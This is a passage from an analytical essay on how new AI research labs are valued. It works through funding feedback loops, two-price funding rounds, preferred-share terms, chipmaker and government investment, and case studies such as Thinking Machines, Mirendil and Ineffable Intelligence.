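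| Eventually | $5 billion | $20 billion | no limit | no limit |

Raising k from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the final valuation four times as high. It also makes the valuation more sensitive to evidence about independent worth, because each extra $1 of that worth eventually adds $10 to the valuation instead of $2.50.

When k reaches 1, the price no longer settles and instead rises by $2 billion every round, although nobody has learned anything new. If k were 1 and F were zero, any price could last, so a lab could be worth $20 billion only because it was worth $20 billion in the last round. When k is above 1, each increase is larger than the one before, until investors run out of money or begin to put less weight on the last price.

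That second possibility can sharply lower a lab's valuation even without bad news about its research. Suppose k has been 0.9 and the valuation has settled at $20 billion. Investors then become more sceptical of earlier prices, and k falls to 0.6. The next valuation is $14 billion, the one after that is $10.4 billion, and the valuation eventually settles at $5 billion, a quarter of what it was.

Both kinds of feedback are part of k. If two-thirds of a k of 0.9 comes from imitation and one-third from what the money lets the lab do, then without the imitation k would be 0.3 and the valuation would settle at $2.9 billion instead of $20 billion. Outsiders can't work out this split from the prices alone. Flapping Airplanes' rise from $1.5 billion to $6 billion is equally consistent with a k of 0 and an F of $6 billion or a k of 1 and an F of $4.5 billion. An investor would need evidence from outside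 the funding rounds to know which is closer to the truth.

### Depending on investors who have yet to invest

Investors are right to give the last price some weight, because a lab that can't raise more money will probably fail even if its idea is right. The economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf call this danger financing risk in *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017). An investor who expects later funding to be scarce has a good reason to turn down a promising company.

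Suppose a lab needs five rounds of $1 billion each. If it gets all five, it will be worth $10 billion on average, perhaps because it has a 10% chance of becoming a $100 billion company. If any round fails, the lab closes and is worth nothing. The table shows the average result for all the investors together.

| Chance that each later round finds investors | Chance that the lab gets all five rounds | Average payoff | Average amount spent | Average profit or loss |
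|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $10 billion | $5 billion | +$5 billion |
| 95% | 81% | $8.1 billion | $4.5 billion | +$3.6 billion |
| 80% | 41% | $4.1 billion | $3.4 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| 70% | 24% | $2.4 billion | $2.8 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 50% | 6% | $0.6 billion | $1.9 billion | −$1.3 billion |

The research is equally good in every row. If investors expect each later round to have a 95% chance of being funded, the first round and each one after it are worth funding, so the money arrives as they expected. If they expect 50%, nobody funds the first round, which also confirms their expectation. The break-even point is about 74%, so a fairly small change in expectations can decide whether a lab gets any money.

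This differs from an information cascade, in which investors follow others because they think the others know something. Here, even an investor who understood the science perfectly would have to guess what other investors will do, since their decisions determine whether the lab survives. A rising valuation is evidence that other investors are still willing to pay, and a failed round suggests that they aren't.

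A lab can protect itself by raising all $5 billion at the start, but its investors then lose the option to stop after a bad result. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that financing risk does the most harm to the most innovative companies, for which that option is worth most, and that some very new technologies may need an overheated market to get through their early years. Their argument gives neolabs a reason to raise $1 billion at once, a practice Etzioni criticises when he compares them with biotechs. A lab that does this gives up some of the benefit of staged funding but is less likely to run out of money between stages.

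Investors with large reserves can also reduce the risk by promising to keep funding a lab. Joshi and colleagues argue that a neolab's backers need enough money to support it at every stage, and that only a few firms in the world can do this. They are advertising NEA as one of those firms, but the theory supports their point, because a lab whose existing investors can pay for the next round depends less on other investors' confidence.

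### How a mark-up helps a venture firm

Venture firms have their own reason to welcome a higher price. A fund regularly reports the value of its holdings to its limited partners, and after a new round it normally values its shares based on the new price. Each share's value is multiplied by roughly the new pre-money valuation divided by the old post-money valuation. If both of Flapping Airplanes' published valuations are post-money, the shares that existed after the seed round, including the founders', rose in total value from $1.5 billion to $5 billion, or 3.3 times. The seed investors' portion rose from $180 million to about $600 million. The other $1 billion of the new valuation is cash from the October investors.

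Suppose a $500 million fund had supplied $60 million of that seed round. Its shares would now be worth $200 million on paper. If its other investments were still worth what it paid for them, the fund's reported value would rise from $500 million to $640 million, although it hadn't received any money from a sale.

Venture firms usually start raising their next fund within a few years, long before most of their companies have gone public or been sold, so limited partners have to judge the firms largely on paper gains. If a lab's mark-up helps a firm raise a new $1 billion fund, the firm earns another $20 million a year in fees. It can also invest the new money in the lab's next round, or in other labs, which supports their prices as well.

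Research on private funds supports the link between paper gains and fundraising. In *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (2017), Brad Barber and Ayako Yasuda found that firms had more success raising a new fund when their current one was outperforming its peers. The effect was larger for firms with weaker reputations, and when sales of portfolio companies backed up the reported returns. Firms also tended to seek new money when their reported performance was near its peak, and among less established firms that performance often declined afterwards.

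Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) found in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* that some firms with poorly performing buyout or venture funds inflated their reported returns while raising money. But these firms were less likely to raise a next fund, which suggests that limited partners often detected the inflation. The best funds seem to have reported values that were too low.

Limited partners may find a neolab's mark-up harder to dismiss. The funds in that study had to estimate what their holdings were worth, so a sceptical pension fund could question those estimates. A mark-up after a funding round comes from a price that another investor paid. The venture firm can report it honestly, and the limited partner has to decide whether the other investor overpaid.

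Early stock-market listings can also help a venture firm succeed later. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) found that each additional listing among a firm's first ten investments predicted a rate of later listings up to 8% higher. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, but the firms showed no lasting ability to pick those places and times. They later invested in later rounds and alongside more investors. The likeliest explanation is that founders and other investors offered them better deals because they had already succeeded. However, the study measures listings, so it doesn't show that a paper gain on a neolab gives investors the same access to better deals.

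Two recent deals show parts of this second loop. Index Ventures raised $2 billion in August 2026 to invest in more AI companies and co-led Flapping Airplanes' $1 billion round two months later, as Stanciuc reports. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz told its own investors in September that Thinking Machines was negotiating a new round at more than three times its last valuation. Andreessen Horowitz had led the previous round, so this was good news for those investors. Neither case shows whether paper gains persuaded any limited partner to invest more.

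### Flapping Airplanes: four times the price in nine months

Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026, when it was a few months old, at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. In October, Index and Lux Capital led a $1 billion round at a valuation of $6 billion. Rojas (2026) notes in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* that the lab still had no product or paying customers. Assuming it had 24 employees, the new valuation was $250 million per employee.

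In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar exit, the January investors needed a 0.9% chance of success to triple their money on average, assuming they kept half of their original ownership share. The October investors needed a 3.6% chance. Success therefore had to look about four times as likely by October, unless the January price was a bargain or the potential payoff had grown.

Most of the public evidence is the founders' description of their work. They want to train models with less data and computing power, and to get more out of each chip. Co-founder Aidan Smith said the lab had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips. Asher Spector said 10% more performance per chip would be extremely valuable, but he was describing a goal rather than a result.

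He is probably right about the value. A method that got 10% more out of the $70 billion Anthropic has committed to spend over the next twelve months would be worth up to $7 billion to Anthropic alone. Demand for chips also grew during 2026, as Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. A lab that promises to save computing power could reasonably be worth more in October than in January even if its research had hardly advanced.

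This explains part of the increase, but it applies to every lab with a similar aim. Nvidia and the large AI companies also have engineers working on the same problem. Index and Lux may have seen private results that set Flapping Airplanes apart. Outsiders can't tell from what the lab has made public whether the two firms paid the higher price because of such results, the growing market or earlier investors' enthusiasm.

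### Mirendil: the price came before the result

Mirendil, which has published more, launched on 24 June 2026 with $200 million from a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins, at a valuation of about $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, had co-led a team at Google DeepMind, and its technology chief, Harsh Mehta, had built the first version of Anthropic's internal research platform. They had a team of 20.

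By September, Mirendil was reportedly negotiating to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. On 21 October it published its main result, which was that one researcher, working with AI agents, had trained a model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million. That sum included the early experiments, the final training run, the data processing and the agents, which wrote more than 99% of the code. On 19 November, Mirendil announced that it had raised the $1 billion. It didn't disclose the valuation, so the $5 billion figure comes only from reports of the talks.

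If the September reports were accurate, investors were discussing a fivefold increase in Mirendil's valuation a month before the public result. They may have seen the work in private, since the training must have been well under way by then. The result could also have helped close the round. But it can't have persuaded outsiders in September that Mirendil was worth $5 billion, because they didn't yet know about it.

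The result is good evidence that a very small team can train a model cheaply, but weaker evidence that Mirendil has an advantage. The lab's research platform, Lor, runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside open-source models and Mirendil's own, so competitors can use many of the same agents. The low cost also raises the question of why the round is so large, since $1 billion would pay for a hundred such projects. Mirendil could use the money to run many projects at once or to train much larger models. Either way, investors are betting that the method will work at a scale the lab hasn't yet shown publicly.

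Kleiner Perkins led Mirendil's first round and co-led its second, so any increase in the valuation also raised the value of shares it already held. Google invested in the second round and supplies Mirendil with computing power. Nvidia joined the seed investors after the launch.

### Thinking Machines: a round that failed

Thinking Machines shows how a high valuation can stop leading to the next one. *Thinking Machines Lab* (Veeravalli, 2026) covers the company's history up to January 2026, and FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation* continues it to late November.

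| Date | Funding | Team | Products and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Raises $2 billion at $12 billion | Began in February with about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI | No product |
| October and November 2025 | Discusses a round at $50 billion or more | Co-founder Andrew Tulloch leaves for Meta | Releases Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, to a limited group |
| January 2026 | The talks fail after the departures | Co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz leave for OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz | Research groups at several universities are using Tinker |
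| March to May 2026 | Nvidia invests an undisclosed amount | 13 of the 42 founding staff have left, but the company has more than 150 employees | Demonstrates a model for natural spoken conversation |
| July and August 2026 | Existing shares trade at a valuation of about $13.5 billion | Co-founder Lilian Weng leaves for OpenAI | Releases its first large open-weight model, Inkling |
| September 2026 | Discusses raising $5 billion to $6 billion at $40 billion or more, pre-money | – | Run-rate revenue passes $100 million |
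| November 2026 | A $5 billion round at $40 billion pre-money is reportedly close | – | Releases Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini |

Between July and November 2025, the valuation under discussion for Thinking Machines rose from $12 billion to $50 billion, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion* gives an upper figure of $60 billion. The main public change was Tinker, a service that lets researchers adapt open-weight models to their own data without managing the computers. One Stanford group used it to raise a model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15% to 50%. This was good evidence that the service worked, but the models came from other companies, and Veeravalli still described Thinking Machines as having no revenue in January.

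On the earlier assumptions, the odds of success investors needed rose from 7% to 30%. One useful tool for researchers can hardly justify that increase. Leonis likewise attributes the gap between the two valuations more to investors' mood than to any public research progress.

The talks collapsed after the January departures, but the price was very high to begin with, and investors may already have had doubts. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI may have seen a chance to damage the fundraising by hiring prominent staff. This was speculation, and the researcher thought people left mainly for money.

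The failed round didn't start the departures. Zoph says he contacted OpenAI's chief executive in October 2025 about returning, before the press reported the $50 billion talks. In January, he, Metz and Schoenholz told Murati that they were unhappy with the company's direction and asked her to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions. They had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta. A higher valuation might have made their shares more attractive, but it wouldn't have settled the argument about who should be in charge.

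After that, the loop may have run in reverse. A lab that can't raise money at a higher price has less to offer its staff, and every departure makes the next round harder to raise. By May 2026, nearly a third of the founding team had left, seven of them for Meta, five for OpenAI and one for xAI. Business Insider reported that some had received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

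The timing has another explanation, however. Startup employees usually receive none of their shares until they have worked for a year, and then receive more each month. Many of the founding staff passed the one-year mark in early 2026. A high valuation can make it easier to leave at that point. Someone with a four-year grant worth $40 million on paper would typically own $10 million of it after a year and could keep those shares after leaving. The remaining $30 million might not compete with an offer from Meta.

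A high valuation also gives rivals a reason to hire a lab's people instead of buying the lab. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines before Meta began recruiting its founders one by one (The Next Web, 2026). If Meta had paid each of its seven recruits $200 million, the total would have been $1.4 billion, less than an eighth of Thinking Machines' $12 billion valuation.

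Thinking Machines lost much of the team that had justified its first valuation, but it could still attract people and computing power without a new public one. Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, left Meta and became the lab's technology chief. The total staff more than quadrupled, and in March Nvidia agreed to a partnership under which the lab would use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's chips.

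It also produced much better evidence. When Thinking Machines released Inkling in July, the model ranked thirteenth on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and first among American open-weight models. Inkling 2 Small, released on 5 November, scored 31, up 18 points from the earlier small model. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* adds that each task in the test cost $1.18 to run, up from $0.20, so some of the improvement came from more computing power per answer. The tenth-ranked model scores 51, and FutureSearch gives Thinking Machines a 14% chance of reaching the top ten before 2028.

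One report in September put Thinking Machines Lab's annualized revenue above $100 million, while another, cited in PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, put it at a few hundred million or more. Either figure is a large increase from a year earlier, when the company had barely begun to sell anything.

Thinking Machines sought a lower valuation in September 2026, when it had its own models and paying customers, than in November 2025, when it had almost none of this. If valuations depended only on public evidence about products and research, the figure should have risen. Investors presumably also considered the four co-founders who had left, and perhaps the failed round itself. The earlier figure may simply have been too high.

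There was no single market price in the meantime. In August, buyers of existing shares valued the company at about $13.5 billion. A few weeks later, investors were discussing a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. Differences between the shares alone are unlikely to explain a threefold gap, though the existing shares may have carried weaker rights and are rarely traded.

By 25 November 2026, nobody had reported that the new round had closed, so Thinking Machines entered December with the same completed valuation as in July 2025, $12 billion. FutureSearch's central forecast is that the company's latest reported valuation will be $45 billion in mid-2027, with a range from $12 billion to $55 billion. The low end allows for another failed round, or for investments whose terms stay private.

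If the round closes on the reported terms, the original investors' shares will be worth 3.3 times what they paid, the same paper gain as at Flapping Airplanes. Dina reports that Nvidia would supply about half the money, and some of that would presumably return to Nvidia as payment for chips. FutureSearch estimates the full cost of the planned Nvidia capacity at roughly $50 billion, so a $5 billion round would cover a tenth of it. Unless customers pay for most of the rest, investors who join now are relying on others to invest after them.

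## How the funding rounds are built and what the headline price means

Investors in Ineffable Intelligence paid two very different prices for their shares. *The Secret AI Startup Financing Trick That Creates Sky-High Valuations* (Forbes, June 2026) reports from the lab's filings that it first sold shares for $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million, then sold more for $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), by the lab's law firm, Cooley, mentions only the second sale and gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) still put the lab's valuation at $5 billion.

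A funding round can be split into tranches, each with its own date, price or conditions. The headline valuation, the one the company announces, normally reflects the highest price anyone paid in the round. Readers can't tell from this figure alone what the average investor paid, what rights came with the shares, or whether the money has arrived.

### Ineffable's two prices

| | $11 million tranche | $1.1 billion tranche | Both together |
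|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $55 million | $4 billion | – |
| Post-money valuation | $66 million | $5.1 billion | – |
| Stake when bought | 16.7% | 21.6% | – |
| Stake after both purchases | 13.1% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Value at the headline price | $667 million | $1.1 billion | $1.77 billion |

The early investors bought 16.7% of the company, and the later sale diluted their stake to 13.1%. They supplied 1% of the money but hold 38% of the shares that investors bought.

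The share price rose about 61 times between the two sales. The shares outstanding after the $11 million sale were worth $66 million at the early price and $4 billion at the later one. The reported rise of about 70 times compares the two pre-money valuations, $55 million and $4 billion, but only the $4 billion includes the shares that the early investors bought.

The blended valuation is the total money invested in a round divided by the total stake investors received. Here it is $1.111 billion ÷ 34.6%, or about $3.2 billion, which is 37% below the headline valuation.

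These figures assume that the $11 million came on top of the $1.1 billion and that Ineffable issued no other shares between the two sales. If it had created new shares for staff, equal to a tenth of the company before the second sale, the share price would have risen about 55 times instead of 61. The blended valuation also treats the two sales as one deal. If the lab had done months of useful work between them, the sales would look more like an ordinary early round followed by an expensive one.

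Assuming the same trillion-dollar exit and later dilution as before, the early investors needed only about a 0.05% chance of success to triple their money on average, compared with 3% at the headline price. An investor who bought the whole $11 million early tranche and then put in another $200 million at the headline price would own 17% of the company at an effective valuation of $1.24 billion, and would need about a 0.7% chance for the same average return.

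Ineffable is unusual because nearly all the money came in at the higher price. A headline valuation is more misleading when a small tranche sets it, because the split of the money matters more than the gap between the prices. Suppose a startup sells $90 million of shares at a post-money valuation of $450 million, then $10 million more at $1 billion. The second share price is only 2.2 times the first, but the blended valuation is $481 million, less than half the headline. At Ineffable the second price was 61 times the first, yet the blended valuation is still 63% of the headline.

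### How two-price rounds spread

Sought-after startups used to raise several rounds in quick succession, each at a higher price. This took up a lot of founders' time, so lead investors began to combine two rounds into one, according to a TechCrunch article carried in StrictlyVC's *Anthropic has more than doubled its ARR in the last 3 months*. The lead investor pays a lower price than the others, who buy at the same time or soon afterwards.

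In Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, Silicon Valley deal lawyer Louis Lehot compares this to "selling the same house twice in the same afternoon." He cites data from Carta, which keeps share records for startups, showing 20 such deals over six to twelve months. These deals became more frequent in late 2025. In his typical case, the second tranche closes three to eight weeks after the first.

Most of the named examples are AI companies with something to sell:

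- **Serval.** Its valuation rose by $600 million in less than a week and passed $1 billion, according to The Currency's *The fundraising tactic AI startups are using to juice valuations*.
- **Aaru.** The market-research startup announced a $1 billion valuation, but its lead investor, Redpoint, bought in at $450 million, as StrictlyVC's *OpenAI files not so confidentially to go public* reports.
- **Gimlet Labs.** It raised $300 million in three tranches at a valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its previous one, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*.
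- **Baseten.** It was preparing a $2 billion round at two prices, the higher of which would value it at up to $30 billion, compared with $13 billion in June (Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*).

A higher price for the second tranche can be fair if something important happened after the first. Lehot mentions a new partnership, a successful product or large customer contracts. An AI startup can sometimes reach such a milestone within days. But when the tranches close at the same time, or almost, the company has hardly had time to change, so the price difference has to come from the buyers.

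### Foody's charge and Maguire's reply

Brendan Foody, co-founder of the AI talent company Mercor, called the practice the "Sequoia scam". He argues that when a firm such as Sequoia buys most of its stake at a lower price, announcing only the higher price misleads staff and angel investors (individuals who put their own money into startups). They accept shares or invest because they think a leading firm paid the headline price.

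Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that he had seen some of this behaviour but that the name was unfair. By his count, it had happened about five times in his seven years at the firm. He told StrictlyVC that other investors will pay "multiples above what we're willing to pay" for a popular company. Sequoia therefore tries to separate the founders' working relationship with its partner from the rest of the capital, which leads to two tranches at different prices.

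Founders have reason to sell shares cheaply to a firm that will help them, but that help can hardly explain the discounts at Aaru and Ineffable. In Hsu's study of MIT startups, investors with a good reputation paid 10% to 14% less for their shares. Redpoint's discount at Aaru was 55%, and the early buyers at Ineffable paid 98% less than the later ones. The early buyers at Ineffable may also have taken more risk, if they committed before anyone else had.

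Maguire's explanation also supports part of Foody's complaint. If Sequoia takes the cheaper tranche because it won't pay the higher price, its participation is no evidence that the higher price is fair. An angel investor who follows Sequoia copies its decision to buy without getting the terms that made the decision sensible. In the information cascades described earlier, everyone in a round was assumed to pay the lead's price. If followers pay more, the lead's decision to join is even weaker evidence for them.

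This criticism applies less well to Ineffable. Cooley names Sequoia and Lightspeed as leaders of the $1.1 billion financing, so both presumably invested a lot at the headline price, regardless of who bought the early shares.

Whether anyone is misled depends mostly on what buyers know. A large fund normally examines a company's share records before it invests. Lehot warns founders that later investors will find the cheaper tranche and ask what changed, and says that some institutions already refuse to join such rounds. A new employee or an angel investor putting in $50,000 rarely sees the same documents. Sequoia and Mercor both have an interest in the argument, since Sequoia profits from the cheaper shares and Mercor competes for staff with companies that announce inflated prices. A company could settle most of the dispute by publishing both prices.

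### What the two prices mean for employees

Startups often pay staff partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed exercise price. If the shares rise above that price, the employee keeps the difference.

American companies normally base the exercise price on an independent appraisal of their ordinary shares, called a 409A valuation after a section of the tax code. PulseAugur's *VCs accused of 'dual-pricing' AI startup valuations* cites experts who say that, in theory, the appraiser should consider the blended valuation and not just the headline. This would help employees by lowering the exercise price. Suppose an employee has options on 0.1% of the startup with a $1 billion headline valuation and a $481 million blended valuation. If the company later sells for $1 billion, options priced from the headline are worth nothing, while options priced from the blended valuation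 bring a gain of about $519,000, before any dilution.

But the appraisal doesn't determine how many options the employee gets. If the company promises "$1 million in equity" and uses the headline valuation to work out the number, the employee receives options on 0.1% of the company. At the blended valuation, $1 million of shares would be 0.21%. The employee gets less than half as many options and may not notice, so a high headline valuation helps with recruiting partly when recruits don't know about the lower price.

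Ineffable is based in London, so British tax rules apply to most of its staff, but the arithmetic is the same. Comparing two job offers requires knowing the percentage of the company each one includes, the price the lead investor paid, and the exercise price.

### Why preferred shares inflate the headline

Even when all investors in a round pay the same price, the headline valuation is usually too high. Startup investors buy preferred shares, which carry rights that founders' and employees' ordinary shares lack, such as the right to get their money back first in a sale. The headline valuation is the price of a preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares, as if all the shares were equally valuable.

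Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a lab, which gives a headline valuation of $1 billion. The lab has an even chance of selling for $1 billion or for $200 million. If it sells for $1 billion, the investor's 10% is worth $100 million. If it sells for $200 million, 10% would be only $20 million, but the investor takes the original $100 million back first. The investor gets $100 million either way, so the price was fair. The lab, however, is worth $600 million on average, so the headline valuation is 67% too high. The other shareholders' 90% is worth $900 million at that valuation, but they will get $500 million on average.

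Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, applied this reasoning to 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion). They took the terms of each class of shares from legal filings and modelled what each class would receive across a range of possible exits. They then found the company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors had paid for them, which also gave a value for every other class.

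Headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 companies had headline valuations more than twice their fair value. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The largest differences came from generous protections for the most recent investors. In 15% of the companies, these investors had a guaranteed return if the company went public. In 24%, they could block a stock-market listing at a low price, and in 30% they would be paid before all other investors. A company can therefore raise its headline price by offering better terms. An investor who would value a company at $800 million on ordinary terms might agree to $1 billion with a guarantee, and the public will see only the $1 billion.

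The 48% average doesn't apply directly to neolabs, because most of the companies studied had products and customers, and many had sold several classes of shares. The right to get money back is worth most in middling outcomes, such as when a lab sells for less than it raised. If a lab will end up worth either nothing or $1 trillion, the right is nearly worthless, because either there is no money to recover or the investor prefers to keep the shares. So the overstatement could be small for a lab like that and large for one that will probably end in a modest sale. Murphy, the Anthropic investor, expects many failures and some large acquisitions among the newcomers, which suggests that these rights will matter to some of them.

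Gornall and Strebulaev's method adjusts for what the shares entitle investors to, while the blended valuation shows what investors paid on average when there are two prices. Better rights may explain a little of the 61-fold gap between Ineffable's two prices, since the later investors have far more money to get back, but they can't account for its size.

### Money that arrives later

A headline valuation can also include money the company hasn't received. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) breaks OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026 into two parts. The first is the $730 billion pre-money valuation at which SoftBank had agreed to buy preferred shares, and the second is $122 billion in new funding. The $122 billion was committed capital, which investors have promised and may pay later. If only half of it had arrived, the same share price would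 have implied a valuation of $791 billion.

Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, so only $50 billion was new. Anyone who adds up funding announcements risks counting the same money twice.

Etzioni objects in *The Virgin Unicorns* that neolabs receive their money in one large round, but the Financial Times's Lex column wrote in September 2026 that much of it comes in stages. Both can be right about the same lab, because it may announce one round at one price and receive the cash over several years. Etzioni's criticism holds only if the investors cannot stop later payments.

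The effect of paying in installments depends on what triggers each payment. An investor who owes $250 million every six months whatever happens can't stop paying, so the lab can plan as though it had the money. If each payment instead depends on a research result, the investor can stop after a failure, as biotech investors do. It is rarely clear from a funding announcement which arrangement applies.

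Conditional payments can also raise the headline price. Suppose an investor puts in $500 million now and promises another $500 million in a year, at the same share price, if an experiment works. The experiment has even odds of success, and the shares will be worth twice their present value if it works and nothing if it fails. The investor therefore makes the second payment only if the shares have become worth more than the agreed price. This means the investor can pay a third more per share than the shares are worth today and still break even on average. The lab announces a $1 billion round at the higher valuation, although on average it will receive only $750 million.

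Labs haven't published enough of their payment schedules to show what fraction of neolab funding is staged. Rounds at the two largest AI companies show that the amounts can be large. OpenAI's round consisted entirely of committed money, and earlier promises made up 23% of Anthropic's. Neither figure is a good estimate for a small new lab, but the $30 billion that Etzioni counts for his twelve labs is best read as money announced, since some of it may not have reached them.

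### Investment that comes back as chip sales

Investors give labs some of their support as computing power, or get some of it back when the labs buy computing power from them. Peterson notes that some investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell them computing services, so they can gain from both the sales and their shares. Ineffable has the same arrangement. Google and Nvidia both invested in it, and in June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to run its systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

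Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 in a lab, the lab spends 60 cents of it on the chipmaker's products, and 70% of the price of those products is profit. The chipmaker earns 42 cents, so its stake costs a net 58 cents. A venture fund buying the same stake pays the full dollar. But the 42 cents offsets the chipmaker's investment only if the sale wouldn't have happened without it.

| Part of the chip spending that depends on the investment | Extra profit per $1 invested | Net cost of the stake | How much more than a venture fund the chipmaker could pay |
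|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42 cents | 58 cents | 72% |
| Half | 21 cents | 79 cents | 27% |
| None | 0 | $1 | 0 |

The popular neolabs are probably nearer the bottom of the table. They have more willing investors than they need, so they would have bought chips with other investors' money. When chips are scarce, a chipmaker that turns down one lab can also sell to another customer. Etzioni writes that Nvidia earns multiples on capital it invests at "near-zero marginal cost", but this is an overstatement, because the stake costs 58 cents on the dollar even in the most favourable row.

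The effect can be much larger if the chipmaker's money persuades others to invest. If Nvidia put $100 million into a $1 billion round and the lab spent $600 million on its chips, Nvidia would earn $420 million, over four times its investment, even if the shares became worthless. Again, this holds only if the round would have failed without Nvidia. That seems unlikely for a round with a dozen eager investors, but more plausible for Thinking Machines' round, where Nvidia would supply about half the money.

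An investment can also affect which chips a lab buys. Nvidia and its competitor AMD have both invested in three of the twelve labs on Etzioni's list. Google designs its own AI chips, yet Ineffable's agreement with Google Cloud uses Nvidia's. Nvidia's shareholding may have influenced that choice, or the lab may have preferred Nvidia's chips. A sale won from a competitor is worth as much to a chipmaker as a new one, so its investment can pay off even when the lab's total spending stays the same.

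Nvidia holds stakes in 34 of the 119 labs in the Leonis count, more than any venture firm. The Leonis report in Sina Tech argues that different investors can rationally pay different prices for the same lab. A cloud company may gain customers for its platform, a defence contractor may gain a military capability, and a parent company may gain intellectual property. A venture fund gets none of these benefits and has to make its whole return on the shares, so it shouldn't treat the price a supplier such as Nvidia is willing to pay as evidence that the shares are cheap.

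### What a government gets for its money

Leonis puts 60 of its 119 labs, with 60% of the money, in a group whose research is expensive to test and slow to sell. The group includes superintelligence labs without products, humanoid robots and drug discovery. Leonis considers the closest precedents to be the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which governments paid for because they wanted the capability and didn't need a profit.

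The British government invested in Ineffable partly for this reason. *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, which the government published in April 2026, presents the investment as a way to make Britain "an AI maker" and calls domestic AI capacity essential to national security and economic power. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, put $20 million into the round and wants strategically important companies to grow and stay in the UK. The government's Sovereign AI fund also invested. It has not disclosed the amount, but it typically invests between £1 million and £10 million.

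The government also offers help that money can't easily buy. According to Sovereign AI (2026), the startups it supports, including Ineffable, get access to the country's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas. According to Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, the government may also become an early customer, which would reassure other investors, and will pay the legal fees of foreign startups that become British companies. The $1.1 billion headline figure includes none of this, so in this respect it understates what the lab received.

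A state fund can pay the same price as a venture fund and accept worse odds. Travers Smith reports that Sovereign AI invests alongside others on commercial terms and wants taxpayers to share in any profit. But a government may only want its money back on average, because it also expects jobs, tax revenue and a stronger research base. At Ineffable's headline price, it would then need a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar exit, compared with 3% for a venture fund.

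The British money was too small to influence Ineffable's price much. If Sovereign AI invested no more than its usual maximum, the two public investors supplied about 3% of the round. Larger public and corporate investors, such as JPMorgan, Samsung and Singapore's state-owned Temasek on Etzioni's list, matter more in other rounds. When a round can't close without investors who want something besides a return, its price may be higher than purely financial investors would have paid.

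## What investors recover when a lab falls short

Some investors expect to get much of their money back even if a lab's research fails, because they think a larger company will still pay for its researchers.

In *The Perfect AI Startup*, the Bloomberg columnist Levine (2025) described two sources of value in a big AI lab. One is the AI it is trying to build, which probably loses a lot of money now but has some plausible path to making an enormous amount later. The other is its staff, whose market value he guessed was "at least $10 million each", and much more for the good ones. Sina Tech similarly compares pricing a neolab to auctioning researchers who have left big companies.

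At $10 million each, Discovery Loop's 43 employees are worth $430 million, or 36% of the $1.2 billion the company raised. The roughly 30 researchers who started Thinking Machines would have been worth $300 million, or 15% of its $2 billion round and 2.5% of its $12 billion valuation. Levine's $10 million figure is a minimum, and a few researchers have had offers many times larger, but each of the 30 would have had to be worth $400 million to match the valuation.

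Most of a researcher's market value goes to the researcher as pay. An AI lab can't sell a researcher the way a football club sells a player, because its contracts don't bind researchers to stay. California, home to many of the labs, doesn't enforce clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. Investors therefore receive only what a buyer will pay on top of the salaries, for instance to get a whole team at once and avoid a lawsuit.

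### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Between March and August 2024, three large technology companies each hired the leaders and many of the researchers of a well-funded AI startup without buying the startup itself.

| Startup | Money raised | Peak valuation | Deal | What investors received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | $4 billion | Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence | 1.5 times their money in the first round and 1.1 times in the second, partly in shares they kept |
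| Adept | $414 million | $1 billion | Amazon hired the co-founders and most of the researchers, and paid the company | Roughly their money back |
| Character.AI | About $190 million | $1 billion | Google hired the two founders and part of the research team, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion, including a licence | Reportedly about 2.5 times the last round's price |

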